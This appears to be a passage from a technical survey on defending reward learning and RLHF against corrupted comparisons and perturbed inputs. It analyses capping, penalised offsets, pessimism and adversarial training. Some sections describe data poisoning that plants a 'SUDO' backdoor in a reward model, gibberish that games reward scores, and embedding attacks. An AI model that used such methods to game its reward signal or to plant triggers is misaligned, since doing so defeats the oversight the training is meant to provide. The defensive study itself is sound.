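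The stability proof works with any algorithm that estimates Σ with a relative error of order ε·log(1/ε), or about 5% for ε = 0.01. Estimating Σ requires no human choices, so a team could record a fresh batch of trajectory pairs with checked sensors and use an ordinary average as the estimate. The error of this average is roughly √(d/n) for d features and n pairs, so reaching 5% with ten features would take about 4,000 clean pairs. The pairs must come from the same behaviour policies as the suspect data, or the whitening will be wrong.

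If a team can't collect clean pairs, it can use a rougher estimate, such as the median size of the difference in each feature. This takes almost no time, but it ignores correlations between features, and Mandal and colleagues' proof doesn't cover it.

### Capping the features

A simpler defence is to limit the length of every difference vector x. The trainer chooses a maximum length c and shrinks any longer x to length c without changing its direction. The gradient of each comparison's loss with respect to θ then has length at most c.

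The cap on vector length has to be close to the length of uncorrupted feature vectors. For trajectories of 50 steps, the natural limit on length is about 14, but four forged comparisons with x = −14 are enough to reverse the weight in the example. Trimming four comparisons doesn't help, because it removes the ones that fit worst and the forged ones fit best. With a cap of 1, the four forgeries have no more effect than four flipped labels, and the fitted weight θ is ln(69/31) ≈ 0.80.

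A cap on vector length distorts honest data if some honest vectors are longer than the cap. Suppose the true weight is 1 and a pair has x = 4, so people choose τ1 about 98% of the time. If the trainer records x as 2, the fitted weight must be 2 to explain the same choices. Discarding long vectors avoids this bias because the selection doesn't depend on the labels, but it removes the pairs that differ most and may leave some directions without data.

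### Penalised offsets

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M for wrong or inconsistent labels. It gives each comparison its own offset, which can explain away a surprising choice, and penalises the offsets so that most of them stay at zero. For a linear reward, write z = o·x as before, u for the offset and λ for the penalty weight. Each comparison contributes

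log σ(θᵀz + u) − λ|u|

What this does to corrupted features follows from a short derivation, which is not taken from the paper. For a positive u, the slope of this expression in u is (1 − P) − λ, where P is the probability of the recorded choice including the offset. If 1 − P is below λ without an offset, u stays at zero. Otherwise u grows until 1 − P equals λ. The comparison's pull on θ is (1 − P)·z, so its size becomes

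min(1 − P, λ)·‖x‖

where P is now the probability without the offset. An outlier's pull therefore falls from nearly ‖x‖ to λ‖x‖. It is smaller, but it still grows without limit as the features grow. Combining R3M with a cap of c would limit the pull to λc.

Solving for the offset gives u = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − θᵀz), which takes almost no time to compute. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* similarly claims that its method, which also alternates between two steps, adds negligible computation to standard RLHF.

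With a single feature, R3M doesn't make it harder to reverse the sign of the weight. The sign still depends on the sum of the comparisons' gradients at θ = 0, and R3M multiplies all of those gradients by the same factor. The attacker still needs one forged x below −45, whatever λ is.

A small λ also makes R3M treat honest dissenting choices as corrupted. In the clean example, the 27 dissenting choices have 1 − P = 0.73. If λ is at least 0.73, the fitted weight stays at 0.995. With λ = 0.5, R3M reduces the influence of those choices, and the weight rises to 1.48.

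The table compares illustrative calculations of the fitted weights in the 100-comparison example. Trimming starts from the ordinary fit and removes as many comparisons as the attacker forged, or one if the data are clean. The filtering row shows the weights assuming the filter removes exactly the forged comparisons.

| Method | No corruption | One x = −20 | One x = −50 | Four x = −14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
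| Maximum likelihood | 0.995 | 0.14 | −0.004 | −0.03 |
| Trimming | 1.03 | 0.98 | −0.005 | −0.04 |
| Filtering, then trimming | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Cap of 1 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Cap of 5 | 0.995 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| R3M, λ = 0.73 | 0.995 | 0.32 | −0.004 | −0.03 |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 1.48 | 0.72 | −0.004 | −0.04 |

The cap of 1 does well partly because every uncorrupted feature vector here has a length of exactly 1. Feature vectors from real trajectories vary in length, so the result with a cap of 5 is closer to what a trainer could expect.

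Neither a cap nor R3M helps against a forged vector of ordinary length in a direction that honest pairs barely cover, such as (0, 1) in the whitening example. The vector is too short for the cap to change. The model can fit the forged choice by raising the second weight, so R3M has no poorly fitted choice to offset, and trimming keeps the comparison. A trainer who can't run the full covariance algorithm should still compare each vector's length with the usual spread in its direction, even if that spread is only a rough estimate.

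## Choosing a policy from the same corrupted data

A trainer with an accurate reward can still choose a bad policy. To compare policies offline, the trainer has to predict where each action leads using only the stored trajectories. Corrupted trajectories can therefore cause errors both in fitting the reward and in choosing the policy.

Suppose a delivery robot can take ten routes, and the reward model gives 1 for an intact parcel and 0 for a damaged one. The data contain 10,000 trajectories, 1,000 for each route. Parcels arrived intact 600 times on the best route and 550 times on each of the others. An attacker then alters 100 trajectories, 1% of the total, so that intact parcels on the best route appear damaged. That route now appears to have only 500 intact deliveries, so a learner that doesn't account for the corruption picks another one. The robot loses an average of 0.05 in true reward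 per delivery, even though the reward model is exactly right.

Label flips can't cause this kind of error, because choosing the policy requires only trajectories and a fitted reward. A team can therefore choose the policy using fresh trajectories from checked sensors, without collecting new judgements. The problem also disappears if the trainer can safely run new policies. For example, a language model trained with Proximal Policy Optimization writes new responses during training, so the trainer doesn't need stored responses to predict what it will write, although a faulty encoder would still cause the new responses to get the wrong scores.

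### From reward error to policy error

Mandal and colleagues analyse the policy step in a linear Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process is linear if the same features determine both the reward and the chance of each next state:

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀθ_h

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀμ_h(s′)

Here h is the step, and μ_h(s′) is an unknown vector of d numbers for each next state s′. For the delivery robot, φ could have ten entries, with a 1 for the chosen route and 0 elsewhere. The vector μ for the state "parcel intact" would then list each route's chance of an intact delivery. This assumption is much stronger than assuming a linear reward, because the features must also predict the next state.

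The expected future reward of an action is also linear in φ(s, a), so a learner only has to fit d numbers per step, however many states there are. The learner works backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, it adds the reward to the estimated value of the recorded next state and regresses the total on the features. A corrupted trajectory can distort this regression through the features, the next state, or both.

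The value of a policy under weights θ is the sum over steps of its average features times θ_h. Each of those averages has length at most 1, so replacing the true weights θ* with the estimate θ̂ changes any policy's value by at most √H·‖θ̂ − θ*‖. This error can count twice, because the learner may underrate the target policy and overrate the one it picks. The result is

suboptimality gap ≤ f(ε) + 2√H·‖θ̂ − θ*‖

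where f(ε) is the loss from the policy step alone. For 50 steps and a reward error of 0.1, the second term is about 1.4. Mandal and colleagues state it with √(Hd) in place of √H, because one of their lemmas allows step features of length √d. Their own definition limits that length to 1, so √H is enough.

### When the data cover every direction

In the simplest of the three cases that Mandal and colleagues study, the comparisons cover every feature direction. In symbols, this condition, called uniform coverage, is

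E[xxᵀ] ⪰ ξL·I

The reward fit already needed the average of (vᵀx)² to be at least ξL. The policy step learns from whole trajectories, so it also needs this bound with x replaced by the sum φ(τ0) + φ(τ1). A feature that both trajectories in every pair share cancels in x, but the trajectories still contain information about what it leads to.

The algorithm fits the reward with the filtering and trimming described earlier, then passes it to a robust offline learner together with the unused third of the data. One call to that learner is enough. Mandal and colleagues use R-LSVI, from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which follows the backward procedure but replaces each ordinary regression with one that tolerates outliers. Ignoring logarithms and constants, its loss is at most

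f(ε) = H^(5/2)·poly(d)/(ξ√N) + H³ε/ξ

where poly(d) is an unspecified polynomial in the number of features. More data reduces only the first term. The bound also says nothing useful unless ε is at most ξ.

No learner can eliminate the second term. When the data spread evenly over d directions, ξ is about 1/d, and *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a lower bound that matches H³dε except for factors of H. In the delivery robot example, each route has a tenth of the data, so an attacker who can alter 1% of all trajectories can alter 10% of those for one route. That changes the route's apparent success rate by up to 0.1, which is dε for d = 10 and ε = 0.01. Doubling the data doesn't help, because the attacker can then alter twice as many trajectories.

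Two later papers prove similar limits using other measures of corruption. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) considers n data points with a total corruption of ζ. It proves that in the worst case, even a learner that knows ζ can't reliably get a gap below order dζ/n. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) studies learners that first estimate how the environment behaves, and proves upper and lower bounds that differ by a factor of H. Both papers study offline reinforcement learning without human comparisons. But the attack on the delivery robot works even if the learner knows the true reward, so the limit also applies to learning from comparisons.

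Combining the reward error with R-LSVI's loss, Mandal and colleagues get a gap of order

((H³ + √(Hd))/ξ)·ε·exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε)))

They summarise the dependence on ε as ε^(1−o(1)), but the extra factor of exp(√log(1/ε)) matters at realistic values. For ε = 0.01, multiplying ε by this factor gives 0.086.

The constants make the guarantee weak for long trajectories. With 50 steps, R-LSVI's second term is 125,000·ε/ξ. If there are ten features per step, the values of two policies can't differ by more than 2·50·√10 ≈ 316, so the bound is informative only when ε/ξ is below about 0.0025. For ξ = 0.01, at most about one comparison in 40,000 can be corrupted.

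### Pessimism when coverage is partial

The second case requires coverage only of a target policy. Its condition compares how much the features vary under that policy and in the data. Let Σ_data be the average of xxᵀ over honest comparisons, and let Σ_target be the same average when one trajectory in each pair comes from the target policy and the other from a behaviour policy. The relative condition number is

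α = max over w of (wᵀΣ_target w)/(wᵀΣ_data w)

Suppose the average squared differences for two features are 1 and 0.01 in the data, and 0.5 and 0.02 for the target. The target-to-data ratios are 0.5 and 2, so α = 2 if the features are uncorrelated. This value is small even though the second feature hardly varies in the data. The policy step requires a similar condition on the features of whole trajectories.

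With partial coverage, the fitted θ̂ may be far from θ* in directions that the data barely cover. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep every θ that explains the comparisons almost as well as θ̂. This confidence set Θ contains each θ of length at most √(Hd) whose average log-likelihood is within ζ of θ̂'s, where ζ now stands for

ζ = 6εH√d + 2(d/N)·log(HN/δ)

The left-hand term allows for corruption, and the right-hand term allows for chance. Suppose the earlier example had 10,000 comparisons instead of 100, still with x = 1 and 73% of choices for τ1. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ζ is about 0.062, and Θ contains all weights from about 0.24 up to the cap of 1.

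The learner then judges each policy by the least favourable θ in the set. It looks for the policy π that maximises

min over θ in Θ of [V^π(θ) − V^ref(θ)]

where V^π(θ) is the value of π under θ and V^ref(θ) is the value of a reference policy. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

This rule is called pessimism. Suppose the data place the first weight between 0.24 and 1 but leave the second anywhere between −1 and 1, and the reference plan has features (0, 0). A plan with features (1, 0) is worth at least 0.24, while a plan with features (0, 2) could be worth anything from −2 to 2. The learner picks the first plan because its worst case is better.

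Pessimism protects against the forged x = (0, 1), which caps, trimming and R3M all missed. No honest pair covers its direction. If one of the 100 comparisons is this forged one, changing the second weight from 1 to −1 lowers that comparison's log-likelihood by 1, and the average over the whole set by 0.01. With two features and ε = 0.01, ζ is at least 0.085, which is larger than this drop, so Θ includes second weights of both signs. The pessimistic learner therefore has no guaranteed gain from pursuing the second feature.

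Θ can also be so large that the learner learns nothing from the data. Setting θ = 0 gives every choice a probability of one half and an average log-likelihood of −0.69, and no θ can have an average above 0. If ζ exceeds 0.69, Θ therefore always contains θ = 0, under which all policies are equally good. No policy can then have a worst-case advantage above zero, and the learner may return the reference policy. For 50 steps, ten features and ε = 0.01, the corruption term in ζ is already 9.5.

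### The cost of estimating gradients

Checking every policy against every θ would take too long, so Mandal and colleagues reverse the order of the search. In a linear process, the highest worst-case advantage over the reference policy that any policy can achieve equals the lowest best-case advantage under any reward in Θ. The algorithm can therefore search Θ for the reward that leaves the least room for improvement over the reference policy. The room for improvement is a convex function of θ, so any local minimum is also a global one, and Θ is convex too. The algorithm repeatedly steps downhill, returning to Θ whenever a step leaves it, and gets close to the minimum.

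Each step requires a gradient, but R-LSVI returns only a policy and an estimate of its value. Algorithm 3 therefore estimates the gradient by changing θ slightly in many random directions and rerunning R-LSVI for each one. If the value estimates can be wrong by f and the change in θ has size m, the estimated slope can be wrong by 2f/m. With f = 0.01, this error can reach 2 when m = 0.01, but only 0.2 when m = 0.1. A larger m also averages the slope over a wider range of θ, which adds a different error. The best compromise sets m proportional to √f, which leaves an error also proportional to √f.

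R-LSVI's own loss is already of order √ε under this coverage condition, so taking another square root gives ε^(1/4). The first square root comes from the regression. In Nika and colleagues' restatement of the robust regression result, partial coverage guarantees only that the average squared prediction error is of order ε. An attacker who can alter 1% of the data can change all the evidence about a direction that occurs in 1% of it. A prediction error of 1 on that 1% gives an average squared error of 0.01, whose square root is 0.1.

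The full bound, ignoring logarithms, is of order

H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4)·d^(3/4)·(αε)^(1/4)

The constant κ measures how much a small change in a choice probability can shift the inferred reward difference. For a reward difference of z, the Bradley–Terry formula gives e^z + e^(−z) + 2, which is 4 at z = 0, about 9.5 at z = 2 and about 22,000 at z = 10. κ is therefore very large when some pairs have a clear winner.

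The method also makes on the order of H^(3/2)·d⁵/ε³ calls to R-LSVI, which is 10¹¹ for one step, ten features and ε = 0.01. At one second per call, they would take about 3,200 years. The theorem requires at least that many comparisons as well. The method shows that a guarantee is possible under partial coverage, but it cannot be run in practice in this form.

### A learner that returns gradients

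The third method avoids estimating slopes from noisy values. For a fixed policy, value is linear in θ, and its gradient is the policy's average feature vector. If the offline learner also returns this vector for the policy it finds, Algorithm 4 can use it as the gradient.

Mandal and colleagues build such a learner from a linear programme whose unknowns are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The constraints require the frequency of visits to each state to match the probability of arriving there. Adding a penalty for violating each constraint turns the programme into a game in which one player adjusts the visit frequencies to raise the value and the other adjusts the penalties. The features reduce each player's variables to H·d numbers. The learner estimates every gradient in this game with a robust average of the corrupted data, then uses a robust covariance estimate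 to recover the average features.

This requires a different coverage condition, a bounded generalised coverage ratio:

mᵀ(Σ_sum)^(−2)m < ν

Here m is the target policy's average feature vector, and Σ_sum is the covariance-like matrix for φ(τ0) + φ(τ1). The condition depends only on the target's average features, whereas α also depends on their spread. If a target policy produces features of +1 and −1 equally often in a poorly covered direction, m is zero in that direction, and ν can be small while α is large. The theorem for the complete method still requires a finite α for learning the reward.

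The gap is now of order ν√ε·H²d^(3/2), and the number of calls is of order 1/(εν), or about 100 for ε = 0.01 and ν = 1. The table shows only how the three bounds depend on ε.

| Coverage condition | Order of the gap | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Calls to the offline learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.01, or 0.086 with the extra factor | 0.001, or 0.014 with the extra factor | 1 |
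| Bounded relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.18 | H^(3/2)·d⁵/ε³ |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1/(εν) |

A bound that shrinks faster as corruption falls isn't always the smaller one. Suppose there is one step and ten features, and the target policy always produces the same feature vector of length 1. If the data's average squared component in that direction is 0.1, then ν = 1/0.1² = 100 and α could be 10. With κ at its minimum of 4, ε = 0.01 and the unstated constants set to 1, the bound based on α is about 16 and the bound based on ν is about 316. Both exceed 6.3, the largest possible difference between two policies here, so neither would help a trainer decide anything. The ν bound becomes smaller only when ε falls below roughly 10⁻¹⁰.

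It is unclear whether any algorithm could improve on ε^(1/4). Mandal and colleagues note that when the learner sees numerical rewards, a low relative condition number is enough to achieve √ε. The extra loss comes from how they estimate gradients, and a better algorithm might avoid it.

### Forged features and the confidence set

The formula for ζ assumes a bound that an attacker may be able to break. Lemma B.1 proves that the true weights fit the recorded choices almost as well as θ̂ does. The proof assumes that each corrupted comparison contributes at most 2LB to the difference in log-likelihood, where L bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector and B bounds the length of θ. Together, the εN corrupted comparisons then contribute at most 2εLB to the average difference over all N comparisons. The proof applies the same bound to the comparisons that trimming drops, some of which may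 also be forged.

The lemma assumes that the length limit holds "for any trajectory", but an earlier part of the appendix claims it only for uncorrupted samples. The limit also holds for forged data if the trainer computes φ from stored trajectories, but not if the attacker can edit a table of precomputed features.

One forged vector in such a table is enough to exclude the honest weight from Θ. Suppose the 100 comparisons with one forged x = −50 are the half of the data used for the reward. With one step and one feature, |θ| can't exceed 1, |x| shouldn't exceed 2, and ζ is about 0.14 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. As shown earlier, trimming that starts from the ordinary fit ends at θ ≈ −0.005. The average log-likelihood is −0.69 there and −1.07 at the honest fit of 0.98. The difference exceeds ζ, so Θ excludes the honest weight, and the least favourable θ in Θ no longer gives a safe estimate.

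A better starting fit doesn't solve the problem. If θ̂ is 0.98, the forged comparison lowers its score so much that even θ = −1, whose average score is −1.03, fits the data better. Θ then contains every weight from −1 to 1, so the learner can't determine whether the feature is good or bad.

Filtering the data first, as in the method for uniform coverage, doesn't readily solve the problem, because whitening requires the uniform coverage this case is meant to avoid assuming. Algorithm 3 fits θ̂ robustly, but it defines Θ using all the comparisons in the reward half, including any corrupted ones.

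A simpler fix is to recompute φ, or to cap each step's feature vector at length 1, which uncorrupted vectors never exceed under the model's assumptions. Every corrupted comparison then stays within the limit in Lemma B.1. Corrupted comparisons can still distort the fit, but ζ accounts for that.

Forged feature lengths can also make the policy step overconfident. Nika and colleagues penalize actions in poorly covered directions and calculate the penalty from the stored features. Their proof assumes that corrupted features have the same length limit as honest ones. If an attacker inserts one vector of length 1,000 among 10,000, the average squared feature in that direction rises by 100, but in honest data it can't exceed 1. The direction then looks well covered even if the honest data barely cover it, and the penalty nearly vanishes.

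### Several agents with different preferences

Nika and colleagues extend the problem to n agents, each with its own label for every pair of trajectories. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. They measure how far a set of policies is from equilibrium by the Nash gap, which adds up how much each agent could gain by such a change.

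Data with unilateral coverage include an equilibrium and every change that a single agent could make to it. The learner needs data on these changes to verify the equilibrium. Suppose two cars meet at a crossing, and in equilibrium one waits while the other drives. The learner must know what happens if the waiting car also drives, or if the driving car also waits.

With uniform coverage, the Nash gap is of order n·ε^(1−o(1)), plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. With unilateral coverage, it is of order n√ε. Both methods compare joint policies one by one, which can take time exponential in the number of agents.

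Nika and colleagues therefore also consider a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator, such as a traffic light, sets a joint plan and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it while the others follow it. The gap remains of order n√ε, and the running time includes a factor of (nd)^log(1/ε). For two agents, ten features and ε = 0.01, that factor is about a million, which is feasible.

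To reach √ε, Nika and colleagues also search a confidence set for an unfavourable reward, but they replace the gradient with a simpler quantity, the robust average features of one behaviour policy minus those of the other. They describe this as biased but accurate enough. The substitution is worth checking closely because the difference doesn't depend on the current θ, so every step moves in the same direction. If the two behaviour policies have the same average features, the difference is close to zero and the search ends near its random starting point, whatever the preferences are. They leave open whether √ε is the best possible rate under partial coverage.

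### Learning online from reversed labels

A learner that can try new policies doesn't need a coverage assumption, because it can collect more data where the data are thin. Ni and Lai study this online setting where the goal is to avoid rare bad outcomes. Their objective is conditional value-at-risk, which is a policy's average reward over the worst fraction q of its trajectories (the worst 5% when q = 0.05).

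In each episode, the learner runs a policy and receives one comparison between the new trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. The attacker may reverse up to C labels over K episodes but can't alter trajectories. A false label does the most damage in directions where the learner has little data, so the algorithm gives comparisons in those directions less weight. It sets the weight before the label arrives, so the attacker can't influence it.

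The algorithm also builds a confidence set for the reward, but it uses the set optimistically, choosing the policy that would be best under the most favourable reward in the set. If this optimism leads to an error, an online learner can discover it by trying the policy, which an offline learner cannot do.

When the learner knows how actions lead to states, the total shortfall over K episodes is of order

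(d/s)·√(K/q) + dC/(s·q)

Here s is the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward differences into choice probabilities. Dividing by K gives the average shortfall per episode. If a share ε of the labels is false, C = εK, and the corruption term becomes dε/(s·q). Focusing on the worst 5% (q = 0.05) makes this term 20 times as large as it is for average reward, while the sampling term grows by a factor of only about 4.5. False labels therefore affect a cautious learner more, because an error about a few bad trajectories can dominate its objective.

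The guarantee doesn't carry over to corrupted features. The algorithm uses the recorded difference vectors both to calculate weights and to track which directions it has explored. A forged long vector could make an unexplored direction look explored, so later false labels in that direction would get full weight. Ni and Lai also cover a learner that has to estimate where actions lead from the trajectories it observes. If an attacker could alter those trajectories, the errors would again affect the algorithm in two ways.

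Ni and Lai tested their algorithm against four attacks on the feedback. Weighting consistently reduced the total shortfall compared with the same robust method without weights. These experiments corrupted labels, so they don't measure how corrupted observations affect the policy step. In the offline setting, Mandal and colleagues describe their simulations in a large grid world as preliminary, and Nika and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

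An experiment could separate the two sources of damage by corrupting only the trajectories used to fit the reward, then only those used to choose the policy, then both. Comparing the true value of the three policies with that of a policy trained on clean data would show which step needs the stronger defence.

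## Protecting reward models that learn their own features

Many neural networks adjust the encoder φ during training, and Mandal and colleagues' proofs don't cover reward models that do this. Researchers have proposed practical defences, but have mostly tested them by altering the inputs to a finished reward model, which is a different problem from corrupted training comparisons.

### What changes when the features can move

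Consider a very small network. It takes one measurement s of each trajectory, multiplies it by v to get the feature, and multiplies the feature by w to get the reward:

r(τ) = w·v·s(τ)

Training adjusts both w and the feature network's parameters, v. A forged comparison therefore affects v too, and v determines the features of every trajectory, including uncorrupted ones. Updating the network also makes any earlier estimate of the feature covariance out of date.

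Small changes to the input can also have large effects. An error of length δ in x, at the last layer, still changes the reward difference by at most δ‖θ‖. But editing a text or an image changes the input to the first layer, and each layer can enlarge the change. If ten layers each double its size, a change of 0.01 in the input becomes a change of about 10 in the features.

Finally, the value function may no longer be convex. The downhill search used under partial coverage relies on the room for improvement over the reference policy being convex in θ. Suppose two actions have features +1 and −1 and the reference policy takes each half the time. With a linear reward, the room for improvement is |θ|, which is convex. With the small network, it is |w·v|, which is not convex because it equals 0 at (w, v) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1 at their midpoint, (1, 1).

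The confidence set has the same problem. In an earlier example, it contained all weights from about 0.24 to 1. The pairs (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) both give a weight of 0.5, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a weight of 0, which is outside the set. In a large network, gradient descent can therefore end at a local minimum, and the guarantees no longer apply.

### Corrupted comparisons and perturbed inputs

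Corrupted training comparisons change the reward that the network learns. Perturbed inputs change only the score that the learned reward gives to a particular trajectory, during policy training or evaluation. The perturbation may come from an attacker, a typing error or the policy itself, as the optimiser exploits errors in the reward.

Filtering, trimming and R3M address corrupted comparisons, but they don't make a cleanly trained network more robust to perturbed inputs. Adversarial training addresses perturbed inputs by adding deliberately perturbed examples to the training data, but it generally assumes that the original labels are right.

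A backdoor combines both problems because the attacker poisons the training data so that a chosen trigger later changes the score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a reward model trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. Adding the word "SUDO" to the end of a prompt could reverse the model's preference between two answers.

### How easily a finished model changes its preference

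*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) transformed the texts in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding typos or extra quotation marks. Accuracy fell substantially across ten of RewardBench's leading reward models, sometimes to below 50%.

In the original benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly relied on the format.

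Even nonsense can score well. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to find nonsense that a reward model would score highly. The reward model they attacked ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Two versions of the attack earned average rewards of 33.6 and 43.8, compared with 17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5. The nonsense beat the reference answer in 97.6% and 100% of cases, respectively. The attack used only the model's scores, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented it.

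Other attacks work on embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words or parts of words (tokens). *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a test for models that score mathematical reasoning. The test adds a few vectors to a flawed solution and adjusts them to raise the reward. In one version the vectors can take any value, and in another a penalty pushes them towards real tokens. An attacker who can only submit text, and can't edit stored embeddings, needs real tokens.

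### Training on altered texts

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Their loss is

(r(y) − s)² + α·(r(y) − r(y′))²

where s is the human rating of response y, y′ is a paraphrase of it, and α = 10. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench before and after the transformations.

| Subset | Original texts, standard training | Original texts, paraphrase training | Transformed texts, standard training | Transformed texts, paraphrase training |
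|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training lowered the reward model's accuracy on the original texts in every subset but raised it on transformed texts in every subset except safety. It also helped when the reward model picked the best of 64 responses or selected responses for further training. A language model judge chose the results over those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

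Other methods look for inputs that fool a particular model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for responses that one reward model scores above an ordinary response but that have high uncertainty, as measured using two reward models. It labels each one as worse than the ordinary response, adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the data and trains a new model from scratch. After two rounds, its own attack no longer worked. Other attacks might still work, and if a response it found was good, the added pair is mislabeled.

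Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared how well several kinds of adversarial training protect reward models and two kinds of search model against several attacks. The reward models started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and learned from two public preference datasets.

They altered the training texts in five ways:

- String edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
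- Token swaps use the model's gradient to find replacements likely to raise the score.
- Injection inserts an unrelated sentence.
- Paraphrasing rewrites the whole response.
- Embedding perturbation moves the token embeddings a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss.

For the first three, they made a single alteration to each response and penalised any increase in its score:

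w·max(0, r(y′) − r(y))²

With w = 0.5, an alteration that raises a score from 1.0 to 1.3 adds 0.045 to the loss. An alteration that lowers the score adds nothing, so this penalty doesn't protect a good response from having its score lowered. Paraphrase training penalises changes in both directions. Embedding perturbation starts at a random point close to the original embeddings, takes one gradient step, and adds the loss at the new point to the ordinary loss.

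To test the models, Tamber and colleagues took 100 prompts, each with one good response and three worse ones. They edited the worse responses for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates per step, and counted a success when an edited response outscored the good one. In the injection tests, they instead added a sentence to the good response and counted any increase in its score as a success. For the natural word swaps in the table, another language model suggested replacements that fit the context. The last column is average accuracy on two ordinary preference benchmarks.

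| Training | String edits succeed | Token swaps succeed | Natural word swaps succeed | Injection succeeds | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| String edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
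| Paraphrasing | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| All except paraphrasing | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Combined training made attacks harder with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but most attacks still succeeded. Attacks also needed more steps. Counting failures as 512 steps, the average for string edits rose from 98 to 276, which implies an increase from about 68 to about 136 among successful attacks alone.

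These results are for medium-strength training. Stronger training on token swaps alone reduced the success rate of string edits to 30% and of token swaps to 42%, and ordinary accuracy was 62.8%. Natural word swaps still succeeded 90% of the time. Some of those successes may reflect real improvements, because success was judged only by the scores and dozens of word changes can turn a bad response into a different and better one.

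A weak test can make a defence look much better than it is. Tamber and colleagues attacked a search model that had been strongly trained against string edits. The attack succeeded 9% of the time when its search was limited to 128 steps with 64 candidates per step, but 78% of the time with the full search.

A larger model isn't necessarily safer either. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, string edits succeeded against 86% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% for the 3-billion model and 84% for the 8-billion model.

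Paraphrase training helped in *reWordBench* but did little in Tamber and colleagues' tests. This may be because *reWordBench* applies fixed transformations, while Tamber and colleagues search for edits that fool the model. A stronger paraphrase penalty might also have helped more. Tamber and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of about 0.001, whereas *reWordBench* set α to 10, although the two weights aren't directly comparable because the losses use different scales.

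Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for a particular input, which adversarial training does not. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the method adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. If the majority is large enough, the smoothed prediction provably stays the same within a certain distance of the input, called the certified radius. With two possible preferences, noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a 98% majority, the radius is about 0.21. Smoothing over embeddings would protect against small errors in their values, but a paraphrase can move them much further.

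### Effects on the trained policy

Tamber and colleagues also used their reward models for RLHF. They trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using reward models of the same size. For each size, they compared a standard reward model with reward models given medium- and high-strength combined training, under two penalties for moving away from the starting model.

At both sizes, policies trained on the adversarially trained reward models tended to stay closer to the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence per token. Policies trained on the standard reward model diverged the most, and those trained on the high-strength version diverged the least.

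For the 8-billion-parameter policies, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of responses to 1,774 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The table compares policies trained on the adversarially trained reward models with those trained on the standard one. Scores run from −2 to 2, and positive scores mean the judge preferred the policies trained on the adversarially trained reward models.

| Training strength | Divergence penalty | Wins | Ties | Losses | Average score |
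|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% | +0.07 |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% | +0.10 |

All four advantages were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but small. The adversarially trained versions won 52% to 54% of comparisons, excluding ties. The differences between medium and high strength were not significant. The significance test accounts for variation in the judge's scores across prompts, but not for variation between repeated training runs.

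The medium-strength reward model was also more accurate than the standard one on ordinary benchmarks (67.8% against 66.9%), which could explain part of its advantage. The high-strength model had almost the same accuracy as the standard one (67.1%) and a slightly higher loss on held-out data. Its policies still did about as well as the medium-strength model's, which suggests that robustness itself helped.

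Staying closer to the starting model probably doesn't fully explain the result. Doubling the divergence penalty should also keep a policy closer, but with the standard reward model it reduced the win rate against the original Llama model from 55.5% to 52.5%. The experiment didn't include deliberately corrupted training comparisons, so it supports adversarial training only as a defence against perturbed inputs.

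### Preparing for nearby datasets

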